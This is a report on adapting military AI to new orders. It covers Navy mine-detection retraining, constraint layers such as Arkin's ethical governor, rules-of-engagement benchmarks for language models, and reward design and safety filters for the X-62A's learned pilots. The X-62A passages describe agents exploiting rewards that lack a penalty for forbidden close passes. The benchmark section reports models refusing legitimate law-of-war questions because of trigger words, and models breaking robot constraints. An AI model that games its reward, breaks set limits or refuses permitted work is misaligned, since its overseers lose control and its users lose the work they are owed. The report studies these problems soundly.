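Domino and DIU both benefit from impressive retraining figures, because Domino sells the platform and DIU has to show that commercial technology works for the armed forces. DIU's original contracts with the five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that Domino won a $16.5 million award in 2025, with the other four companies as its partners. These interests don't make the retraining figures false, but a commander moving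 drones to an unfamiliar sea would be wiser to allow a month than a few days.

### The 2026 contract and the Strait of Hormuz

Domino won its next contract during the war with Iran. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists an award of $16.6 million for one year of work. The Navy can extend it for four more years, which would bring the total to about $99.7 million. The notice describes the purchase only as "machine learning" to improve systems throughout the department, and does not mention mines or the Strait of Hormuz.

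The connection to Hormuz comes from a Reuters report, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), which described the contract as an expansion of Domino's role in AMMO that could speed up the search for Iranian mines. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, gave the example of drones trained to find Russian mines in the Baltic. He said that with Domino's software, the Navy could have them ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". The Navy had no immediate comment.

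Robinson's figure of one week is shorter than the two weeks his company had given for retraining alone. That figure also seems to depend on the Navy already having labelled images of Iranian mines, or getting them within days. The Navy may well have such images from earlier work, and it could lay replica mines on a similar seabed to produce more, but it could not have counted on finding many mines in the strait itself. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which is based on Financial Times reporting, cites an International Maritime Organization estimate of about 80 mines in key shipping lanes but mentions only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship in May.

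On 27 August, Admiral Cooper of Central Command announced that American forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). The operation had taken four months, mostly at night. Robotic boats and underwater drones searched with sonar. Divers then attached explosive charges to suspected mines, or crews destroyed them with robotic craft. Shipping executives were confident about the southern part of the strait, near Oman, but less certain about the rest. It is unclear whether any of the drones used a model that AMMO had retrained, so the clearance is not evidence for Domino's claim.

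The Navy still has good reason to want quick updates. Iran can lay new mines, and American forces said they had struck launchers on Larak Island that were about to fire mines into the strait. In September, Iranian media reported the capture of a REMUS 600, the commercial drone that the Navy's Kingfish mine-hunter is based on. If Iranian engineers could extract a detection model from a captured drone, they could test mine disguises on it until they found one that worked. The Navy has close to 90 Kingfish and ordered 82 more of the smaller Lionfish in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. A weakness in one detection model could affect many of these drones.

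### The same detector where targets are rare

A detector's alerts can also become less reliable even when the images look the same as before. Suppose software finds 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. A headquarters first uses it near the front, where one vehicle in ten is military, and then on roads further back, where one in a hundred is. It examines 10,000 vehicles in each place.

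| | 10% military | 1% military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Civilian vehicles | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 15% |

If p is the share of vehicles that are military, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). The model's two error rates are the same near the front and further back, so a test that measured only those rates would show no problem. But an officer who has learned near the front that two in three alerts are correct will be wrong most of the time if he treats alerts the same way further back.

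Retraining would restore the old reliability only if it cut the share of civilian vehicles flagged from 5 percent to about 0.45 percent, which would mean 45 false alerts for every 90 correct ones. Engineers could raise the threshold for an alert, but the software would then miss more military vehicles. It is usually easier to tell officers how many alerts to expect to be wrong and to require a second source before anyone acts on an alert.

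Mine-hunters face the same problem, because fish traps, rocks and wreckage usually far outnumber mines. The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026), a contest for commercial mine-hunting drones, gives an idea of the accuracy the Navy wants. For mines on the seabed, the preferred probability of classification is at least 60 percent, and the preferred probability of false alarm is at most 40 percent. These are goals for entrants, so they don't show how well AMMO's models work.

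The second target could refer to either the share of harmless objects that the drone flags or the share of its alerts that are false. Suppose there are 80 mines among 8,000 objects on the seabed, and a drone correctly classifies 60 percent of the mines, or 48. If it also flags 40 percent of the harmless objects, sailors have to deal with 3,168 false alarms. If instead 40 percent of its alerts are false, they have to deal with 32. In both cases, the drone misses 32 of the 80 mines on that pass. Two detectors' false-alarm rates can be compared directly only if they are calculated the same way.

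The contest includes a trustworthy test, because the Navy planned to try the drones where it had laid mine shapes itself and would know the right answers. In a real strait, nobody has a complete list of the mines, though a senior Iranian official has claimed that Tehran alone does.

### A new seabed and a new order

New images of the seabed can teach a model to find the same kind of object in different surroundings, but they don't help much when an order concerns a different kind of target. In the summer of 2026, for instance, Washington warned that it would attack vessels trying to lay new mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A model that finds mines on the seabed can't identify such a vessel, even if engineers retrain it on many more images of the seabed there.

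The Navy has been exploring whether AMMO's tools could also help it identify ships and aircraft. Engineers could use the tools to train a model on pictures of small boats, but a crew dropping fish traps may look much like a crew dropping mines. To apply the order, people would need labelled recordings of what crews do over time, and probably intelligence about who they are. They would also have to decide how much evidence to require before an attack, which can't be determined from sonar data.

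Some orders would require no retraining. If a ceasefire allowed American forces to destroy mines in the shipping lanes but not in Iranian waters, the model could keep finding mines in both areas, while commanders drew a boundary on the map and told divers which mines to leave alone.

With AMMO, software does most of the first search through the images, and fewer sailors review what it finds. People still decide whether to destroy a suspected mine. The Navy can probably deliver an existing model in days and adapt one to a new seabed in two to four weeks, if it has new labelled images and a separate test set with known answers. Without this data, engineers may only deliver a bad model sooner. Depending on the order, adapting to it may require only a line on a map, or new labels and a different sensor.

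## The ethical governor and its successors: writing rules of engagement into software

Software can enforce a boundary on a map by itself, and engineers have tried for about two decades to make it enforce other rules of engagement. Their usual design is a constraint layer, separate software that checks each action the decision-making model proposes against stated rules and can block it. If the rules are kept outside the model, a commander should be able to change them without retraining it.

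### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed the best-known constraint layer for weapons. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He called the design an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the machinery that carries them out.

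Suppose the robot's software proposes an attack. Let λ be its certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and τ the certainty that the mission requires. Each prohibition F is true if the attack would violate it, and each order O is true if it requires the attack. The governor lets the weapon fire only if

λ ≥ τ, and (not F₁ and not F₂ … and not Fₙ), and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₘ).

The robot may attack only if it is certain enough of the target, the attack violates no prohibition, and at least one order requires it. If the attack meets these conditions, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm low. The amount of harm it allows depends on the target's importance, graded from one to five. Grade two allows low collateral damage, and only grade five allows high collateral damage.

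Each rule was a record in a database, with an English description, a logical formula and an on/off switch. Arkin kept the law of war in a long-term store that nobody could change without permission from two people. He put each mission's rules of engagement in a short-term store that staff could replace before each operation.

Operators could also overrule the governor. One button would stop any attack. To force an attack that the governor had blocked, two people would have to sign, and military lawyers would receive a message to review afterwards.

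The third condition is stricter than most rules of engagement, which permit attacks without requiring them. Somebody therefore has to rewrite "troops may attack convoys" as "troops must attack convoys" before the robot can attack any. A gunner with permission to fire on the launcher beside the farm may decide that it isn't worth a shell, but a rule rewritten this way removes that choice.

### A cemetery and a taxi

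Arkin and his students built a prototype of the governor and tested it on a simulated drone with invented weapon data. They set up the drone's own software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although the bomb might kill people in the taxi.

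The software applied its formulas correctly, but one formula did not match the rule it came from. The English description prohibited attacks on cultural property, while the formula prohibited attacks on any target near it, which is why it protected the soldiers. For the hospital, the governor allowed a nearby attack as long as the bomb would not damage the building. A lawyer could defend either approach, but a programmer had chosen between them before the drone took off.

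The governor's search for the least harmful option was also limited. It began with the most effective weapon and tried a weaker one only if the harm was unacceptable. In the invented data, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and could hurt civilians within 20 feet. The governor stopped searching once it found an acceptable way to drop the bomb. Some commanders would have preferred to fire the drone's four Hellfires, which together would have had about a 59 percent chance of destroying the convoy if each shot was independent, and might have spared the taxi.

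These simulations showed that the logic worked, but Arkin's team openly assumed, without testing, that a drone could recognise a combatant. Researchers still make similar assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) assumes that its hypothetical weapon has a trusted recognition system with reliable scores for proportionality, to focus on how to weigh them.

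Arkin called the first steps in his 2007 report "very preliminary and subject to major revision", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). He told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the governor.

### A rules card with five clauses

Troops often carry a card with a simplified version of their rules of engagement. Suppose the brigade facing the rocket launcher receives the invented card below, and the brigade's engineers write its rules into a constraint layer for an armed drone.

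| Clause | On the card | What the software compares | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside Zone North | Coordinates with a shape on a map | Navigation |
| Hours | Attack only from 20.00 to 05.00 | The time with two numbers | A clock |
| Target class | Attack only rocket launchers of declared enemy forces | A label and its certainty with a list and a threshold | An image classifier, and intelligence about who owns the launcher |
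| Civilian harm | Accept no more than two expected deaths | An estimate with a number | A blast model, and a count of the people nearby |
| Approval | The brigade commander approves each strike | A signed message with a name | The commander |

The drone may fire only if all five clauses hold. A competent programmer could write the comparisons in an afternoon, but the facts in the last column are much harder to get right, and the layer can't detect errors in them. The school in Minab might well have passed as a target under a card like this one, because the database record was wrong.

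On Tuesday, the brigade learns of a field clinic near the farm and forbids attacks within 500 metres of it. Staff add a circle to the map. The software needs no retraining because it already compares coordinates with shapes. Engineers can check the edit by replaying old cases, as they could with an Aegis setting.

The brigade still has to decide whether the ban covers only the target's position, as in Arkin's cemetery formula, or also the effects of the bomb. A launcher 700 metres from the clinic is outside the circle, but hitting it with a bomb that can injure people 600 metres away could injure people well inside the circle.

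When a ceasefire begins on Wednesday, the third clause changes from covering "declared enemy forces" to covering only "persons showing hostile intent". An engineer can add a condition called HostileIntent in seconds, but no sensor on the drone measures intent. Suppose a man at the farm gate watches a patrol come up the road and talks into his phone. The video would look the same whether he was giving the patrol's position to a rocket crew or telling his wife to keep the children indoors.

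No list of signs of intent, including the one Cole and colleagues give, is conclusive. If engineers gave each sign points and let the drone fire when the total passed a threshold, they would replace a soldier's judgement with a programmer's guess about people the programmer has never seen.

It is better to let an operator make the judgement and enter the answer. The software can then check everything else, and it may still detect that the operator has the wrong coordinates. This works only if the drone has a link to the operator and the operator has watched the man for long enough.

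The new clause also requires changes to the others. Troops under attack can't wait for the brigade commander, and somebody may threaten them at noon or outside Zone North. If engineers changed only the third clause, the drone would be unable to defend the patrol for 15 hours a day.

### Why laws are hard to program

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, describes three difficulties for any machine that is supposed to follow the laws of war. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

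The first is that laws contain many kinds of rule. A computer instruction gives an exact condition and an exact action. Legal rules range from nearly that exact to very general, and they may permit, require or forbid an action. The card's hours clause is exact, whereas the duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies at every moment without specifying exactly what to do.

The second difficulty is that the rules use words that are open to interpretation. Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that this rule can be very restrictive or very loose, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Arkin's prototype avoided a similar problem with the word "excessive" by using a table that matched five grades of importance with four levels of collateral damage. Like the Israeli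 limits on civilian deaths, the table settled in advance what counted as excessive.

The third difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that people have to apply many rules together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. To judge one of these attacks, a person has to consider both the conventions and the local rule, and the purpose of each. A layer that checks clauses one at a time can handle such a conflict only if a programmer foresaw it.

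Schieman does not claim that engineers can never overcome these difficulties. He also takes seriously the objection that commanders may only need a machine that behaves lawfully, not one that understands the law, and that engineers might achieve this by training it on many examples of lawful attacks. He answers that such a machine might learn a rule close to the ban on targeting civilians, but with exceptions that nobody intended or could find by inspecting the model. It would also perform worst in situations unlike its training examples.

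With such a model, the brigade would have no clause to edit on Tuesday. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) wanted training methods that would leave military doctrine "baked in". They also admired how officers on an Aegis ship prepare packages of settings before each deployment for the captain to activate. The two are hard to combine, because a captain who can switch off a package can't easily remove doctrine trained into a model. A constraint layer on top of a learned model, such as the software that has flown the X-62A test aircraft, would at least keep the simpler rules editable.

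### Rules for weapons and rules for their users

Rules of engagement omit a good deal because they are written for trained people. In a 2021 chapter, Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that the classic system of rules can handle autonomous weapons. But he thinks armed forces may eventually have to write rules for particular weapons instead of for operators.

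According to his notes, the standard catalogues of rules contain blanks that drafters fill in for each operation. This format would suit software well. He also notes that the rules do not normally state that all force must be necessary and proportionate, because drafters take this as understood. Software that executed only the printed text would not apply this requirement, so rules for a weapon would have to state it.

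Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes using rules of engagement to regulate the people who operate AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests rules that limit a system to certain zones or tasks and specify whether an operator must control it directly or may just supervise it. Other rules could set time checks, require operators to refer unexpected events to a superior, or establish when an algorithm that has developed new features needs a fresh legal review.

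This is the most practical of the proposals, because a headquarters can change most such rules by sending a message, without changing the code. But it relies on operators to notice that something unexpected has happened.

In November 2024, lawyers, officers and engineers met in The Hague and tried drafting such instructions for a fictional case. According to the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025), they agreed that rules of engagement remain the foundation, but that AI may need more flexible directives written for each context. That seems sensible, because a numbered rule suits a permission such as "attacks on launchers are allowed", while an instruction to stop using one classifier until its engineers have tested it in snow belongs in a directive.

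### What ASIMOV set out to measure

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, has a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. It gave contracts for this to seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. In its announcement, DARPA (2024) ruled out building weapons, autonomous systems or the algorithms for them. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said that nobody knew whether it was possible. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, reported that the work was to last 24 months.

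The clearest result so far is probably a test framework that Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe in *REBAR*. They credit DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but several of them work for Kitware, which held one of the seven contracts, or for Duality, which, according to its press release (Duality AI, 2025), joined Kitware's team on the programme.

A user describes a mission in ordinary language, and the framework turns the description into thousands of simulated variations, with different weather or more bystanders. It then scores the system on measurable items, such as whether the system detected a particular vehicle. Diller and colleagues broke five broad principles into 135 of these items.

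Diller and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone usually completed its task and classified civilians well. But it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in easy configurations, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The fault was mostly in what the drone did after recognising civilians, so a prohibition like Arkin's, on marking any target near a person labelled as a civilian, might have fixed much of it.

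An official who compared only the scores could prefer a system that failed a check to one that passed them all. In one worked example, a system faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, it scores 30, the lowest difficulty, with 100 percent confidence. If it fails the easiest check, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 percent.

New rules can also require a new test. Diller and colleagues say that updating the list of measurable items is highly labour-intensive because it requires people who know both robotics and the military task. If the brigade changed its card to cover hostile intent, experts would have to decide what a simulated person with hostile intent looks like, which is the same problem the engineers faced when they tried to score the man at the gate.

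### AULA and executable law

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a broader system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), intended mainly for AI agents in business and government. A register would tie each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. Each system would also have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with executable clauses that software would evaluate whenever the system acted. The instrument could apply legislation and court decisions as they stood at that moment.

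Their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons, and they discuss treating a mission plan as one of these instruments. They also distinguish deterministic clauses from those that need semantic evaluation. On the brigade's card, the area and hours would be deterministic, while hostile intent would presumably need semantic evaluation. Sorting the clauses this way is useful, but it does not supply the missing judgement about the man at the gate.

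AULA might do more for accountability. If Lavender had run under such a system, there could have been a record of who lowered the cut-off, when, and on whose authority. Blycha and colleagues also want a way to revoke a system's authority immediately. The order to revoke it would have to be transmitted, so it would not reach a Ukrainian drone that had lost its link.

Their open questions include empirical validation and a threat model, which is an account of how an attacker might abuse the system. The threat model matters more in war than in business, because an enemy who could forge a revocation might ground every drone in a brigade.

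| | What people have built | What they still propose or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | A prototype in a simulator, with invented weapon data | Reliable recognition of targets, and use on a real weapon |
| *REBAR* | A simulation framework, tried on one simple drone program | A general scale of readiness for autonomous systems |
| AULA | Open-source protocols, by its authors' account | Registers, and mission plans as executable instruments |

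### Language models as readers of the rules

A language model could in principle read the card in English, so engineers would not have to translate it into formulas. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on military rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Each question had three options, so random guessing would get about two-thirds wrong.

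| Model | Share not answered correctly | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 | 4.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.7% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 17.6% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 0% |

Most of the models were small or already old when the results appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The questions are also easier than a real decision. One describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as a commander would have to.

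The published sample questions also don't quote the rule they test, so a model must rely on its training, which can't include an order that a headquarters issued this morning. A more useful test would give the model Monday's rules-of-engagement card and then Wednesday's, describe the same man at the same gate each time, and count how often the answer changed when it should.

Limited evidence suggests that the wording of a question affects how models answer it. When Johns and colleagues looked at the refusals, they found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some models' filters against violence. They had used three families of models to draft the questions, and the models under test made the most mistakes on those drafted by GPT. But Johns and colleagues did not put the same question in different words, so they could not measure how much wording matters. They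 could do so easily by replacing "engage" with "fire on" throughout and counting the answers that changed.

Obeying a limit while looking at a scene appears to be harder than answering questions about it. *ARC* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test, confusingly called ASIMOV-2.0, of whether models respect a robot's physical limits, such as how much force it may use. Every leading model in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30 percent of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The test concerned robot safety and used models from 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about strikes.

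Language models may be more useful for finding gaps in a rule before anyone issues it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a method in which a model generates an awkward case for a rule and then amends the rule to be more general. A legal adviser could use the awkward cases to improve the brigade's card. The adviser should be more cautious about accepting the amendments, because more general rules tend to use vaguer words, which makes Schieman's second difficulty worse.

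Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checker that flags doubtful outputs and passes them to a person. A language model could do this job if it were allowed to stop strikes but not to approve them. A wrong objection would take up a reviewer's time or, at worst, cause a missed target, whereas a wrong approval could kill civilians. The test's accuracy figures combine both kinds of mistake, but anyone choosing a checker would need a separate rate for each.

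### Soldiers as the standard

Arkin answers most of these criticisms by saying that soldiers break the rules too. Schieman recounts that Arkin cites an Army mental health survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A robot would feel no anger or fear, and engineers could program it to be more cautious than a soldier about harming civilians. Arkin thinks machines need only do better than people, and Schieman finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason for adopting such weapons.

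The human standard can be low. In the Australian experiment's camera clips, a machine that never fired at anyone holding only a camera would easily have outperformed the trainee officers. A robot can also wait until somebody shoots at it. It would then only have to judge whether a person has fired, which is easier than judging hostile intent. Waiting wouldn't help much if the robot were guarding a patrol, since the first shot might kill a soldier.

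Soldiers and machines with the same error rate pose different risks. Suppose 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 drones each misjudge one person in 100. The soldiers' mistakes will vary with their mood, training and eyesight. The drones run the same program, so if it misjudges people carrying irrigation pipes, every drone in a farming district may make the same mistake on the same morning. Engineers can correct all the drones with one update, but only after somebody notices the mistake.

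Nobody has yet compared soldiers and machines on the same realistic decisions under the same rules of engagement, so Arkin's claim remains untested. His argument also doesn't require an autonomous weapon. Software applying the rule about cameras could instead warn the trainees, or lock their trigger until a second person agreed, and this would prevent many of the same deaths.

A constraint layer moves some decisions from commanders or crews during the mission to programmers and legal staff before it. One example is deciding what counts as "near" a hospital. Staff can change an area, an hour or a numerical limit within minutes if the software already measures the quantity, and they should then rerun old cases to check the change. A rule about hostile intent needs either a person to judge intent or a new system, and nobody has shown that such a system would work.

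## The X-62A test aircraft: giving a learned pilot new rules and missions

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that software can fly it. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used it in 2022 and 2023 to test software pilots trained by machine learning. A learned pilot has no written rules to edit, so its developers need another way to make it follow a new order.

### Rewards and missing rules

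Developers trained these pilots, which they call agents, by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent starts with a policy, a function that turns readings such as position and speed into commands such as a roll or a throttle change. It flies a simulated fight, a formula scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected score. The formula can include anything the simulator measures. For example, *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) uses a formula based on operational metrics. ACE's agents went through "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

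Suppose a win adds 100 points, a loss subtracts 100, and passing within 50 feet of the opponent raises the chance of winning from 60 to 65 percent. The close pass raises the expected score from 20 points to 30, so training will favour it. A human pilot would know that the Air Force forbids such a pass, but the formula includes no penalty for it.

ACE began with agents like this. In August 2020, an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reported. But its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). ACE's early simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers added one before the live flights. The 5–0 score is therefore a poor guide to how the agent would have done under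 the rules its opponent normally follows.

### Twenty-one flights

The live flights began in December 2022 with agents from four developers, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, two aircraft flying straight at each other would close that distance in 1.1 seconds.

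Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights. They had so little time to react that they could not have been the main protection against a collision. The team also built up gradually, from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes.

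The agents had to obey training rules, which pilots follow to prevent deaths in mock fights. The U.S. Air Force's general manual, *AFMAN 11-214* (2022), requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night or in bad weather. It bans unrestricted manoeuvring below 5,000 feet and requires pilots to break off nearly head-on gun attacks inside 9,000 feet. It is unclear whether ACE used the same values.

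Rules of engagement can be much harder to follow than these safety rules. In a mock dogfight, everyone knows which aircraft is the opponent, so nobody has to decide whether it is hostile. ACE tested whether agents could respect limits that instruments can measure, not whether they could identify a target.

Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or roughly 5,000 lines per flight. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) dates those flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights started. The number of lines doesn't show how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining a neural network can alter every manoeuvre without changing a line of code. Johns Hopkins APL, which coordinated the updates, also lists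 changes to test points, network constraints and control laws. Much of the work was probably ordinary engineering around the learned pilot.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62A's safety trip system lets teams fly new agents without airworthiness problems. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily. But a new type of agent took much longer, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot.

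| Change | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between versions of an agent | In flight, between mock fights | Defense One |
| Update an agent from flight data and fly it again | Hours | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Update the flight control laws | Overnight | Flying |
| Train a new type of neural network and fly it | Within six months | *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* |

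A combat drone has no safety pilots to take over if an update is faulty, so its engineers should expect to spend longer testing before each flight.

Officials withheld the agents' win-loss record in the live dogfights for "national security reasons", saying only that the agents had performed well. It is also unclear how often safety software overrode an agent. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video for the claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. That record covers the agent, the safety software and the test plan together, so an agent that repeatedly tried to break a rule and was blocked each time would have the same record as one that never tried.

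### Three ways to impose a minimum distance

Suppose an agent has learned only to win, and a commander wants it to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft. A week later, the commander raises the distance to 1,000 feet for night flights. Developers could retrain the agent with a penalty for flying too close, train it to accept the minimum distance as an input, or add a separate check that blocks forbidden manoeuvres. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017), a proposal for combat drones, combines versions of all three.

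In the earlier example, a close pass earned the agent ten extra points on average. If developers deduct five points for each pass inside 500 feet, a close pass still gains five points, and the retrained agent will keep making it. If they deduct 50, the agent should stop, but it may also learn to stay so far away that it rarely wins. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the agent may break the rule in situations that seldom came up in training. If the minimum distance is raised to 1,000 feet, developers have to train the agent again.

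Developers can make the minimum distance an input by setting a different value for each simulated fight, perhaps between 300 and 2,000 feet, giving the agent that number and penalising it for going closer. An operator can then enter 500 feet by day and 1,000 at night without retraining the agent. The agent may behave unpredictably if someone enters 5,000, because it never trained with a value that high. It may also have learned to ignore the number if close passes were rare in training. Developers also have to anticipate each kind of rule before training. This agent would have no input for an order not to fire on aircraft escorting an airliner.

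Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that ACE's simulations covered a range of "mission rules of engagement", so developers may have varied some rules in this way. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that ACE gave its teams fixed observations and a fixed task, so the agents probably had few such inputs.

An outside block is a constraint layer for the agent's flight commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a mathematical version. In a simplified form, let d be the distance between the aircraft in feet and h = d − 500 the margin that remains. The filter accepts a command only if

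dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α determines how cautious the filter is. The aircraft may close the distance no faster than α times the margin. If α is 0.5 per second, the limit is 1,000 feet per second at a distance of 2,500 feet, 500 at 1,500 feet, and zero at 500 feet. When the agent's command would break the limit, the filter substitutes a permitted one, usually the closest it can find. Changing the rule to 1,000 feet means changing one number.

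The method's safety proof depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and correct measurements. The researchers also tested the filter in a simulation of the X-62A, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning flying towards another aircraft. That controller had learned to hold steady, level flight, so the test was much less demanding for the filter than a dogfight would be.

A filter can also be too cautious. If two aircraft were approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour and would pass 600 feet apart, they would obey the 500-foot rule. The simplified filter would still intervene when they were about 4,000 feet apart, because they were closing too fast. In combat, an enemy pilot who worked out the limit could fly straight at the drone to make it turn away.

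Blocking a manoeuvre is also harder in the air than in a simple simulator. In *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025), the simulator cancels any move that would take the jet out of bounds and leaves the jet where it was. A real jet can't stop in mid-air, so the filter always needs a safe manoeuvre to use instead. If the only way to keep 1,000 feet from another aircraft is to dive below the 5,000-foot floor, someone must have decided beforehand which rule to break.

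| Method | To go from 500 to 1,000 feet | What testers must check again |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Retrain | All of the agent's flying, since retraining can change manoeuvres that have nothing to do with distance |
| Input | Enter a new number | Fights at the new distance, including in combination with other settings |
| Outside block | Change a number in the filter | The filter, its distance measurements, and how the agent flies after the filter has overruled it |

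The last check is easy to overlook, but an agent trained without the filter may respond to each correction by steering straight back towards the other aircraft.

For a rule about distance, developers would do best to give the agent the current limit as an input and also use a filter to block actions that would break it. The agent could then plan its fight around the limit, and the filter would catch most of its mistakes. ACE also seems to have combined training with outside checks. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connects every agent to the X-62A and implemented training rules and safety protocols in it.

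### Mission software for combat drones

The Air Force planned to use lessons from ACE in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will accompany piloted fighters. It hopes to field at least 1,000 of them to conduct strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare and to serve as decoys. The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

Each drone has two main layers of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces, while mission software tells it where to go and what to do there. The layers communicate through a government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so the Air Force can buy them from different companies. By February 2026, the Air Force had integrated outside suppliers' mission software into both models, from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A (Air Force Times, *US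 Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026). In June, it awarded contracts for both aircraft and software (Singsit, *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*, 2026).

The YFQ-44A has since switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a flight, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests as USAF plans further*. This is good evidence that the Air Force can replace a supplier without rebuilding the aircraft, which should make it less dependent on any one company than it was on Anthropic in Maven. As with Maven's language models, testers still have to check each replacement, and here they must repeat the checks on each type of aircraft.

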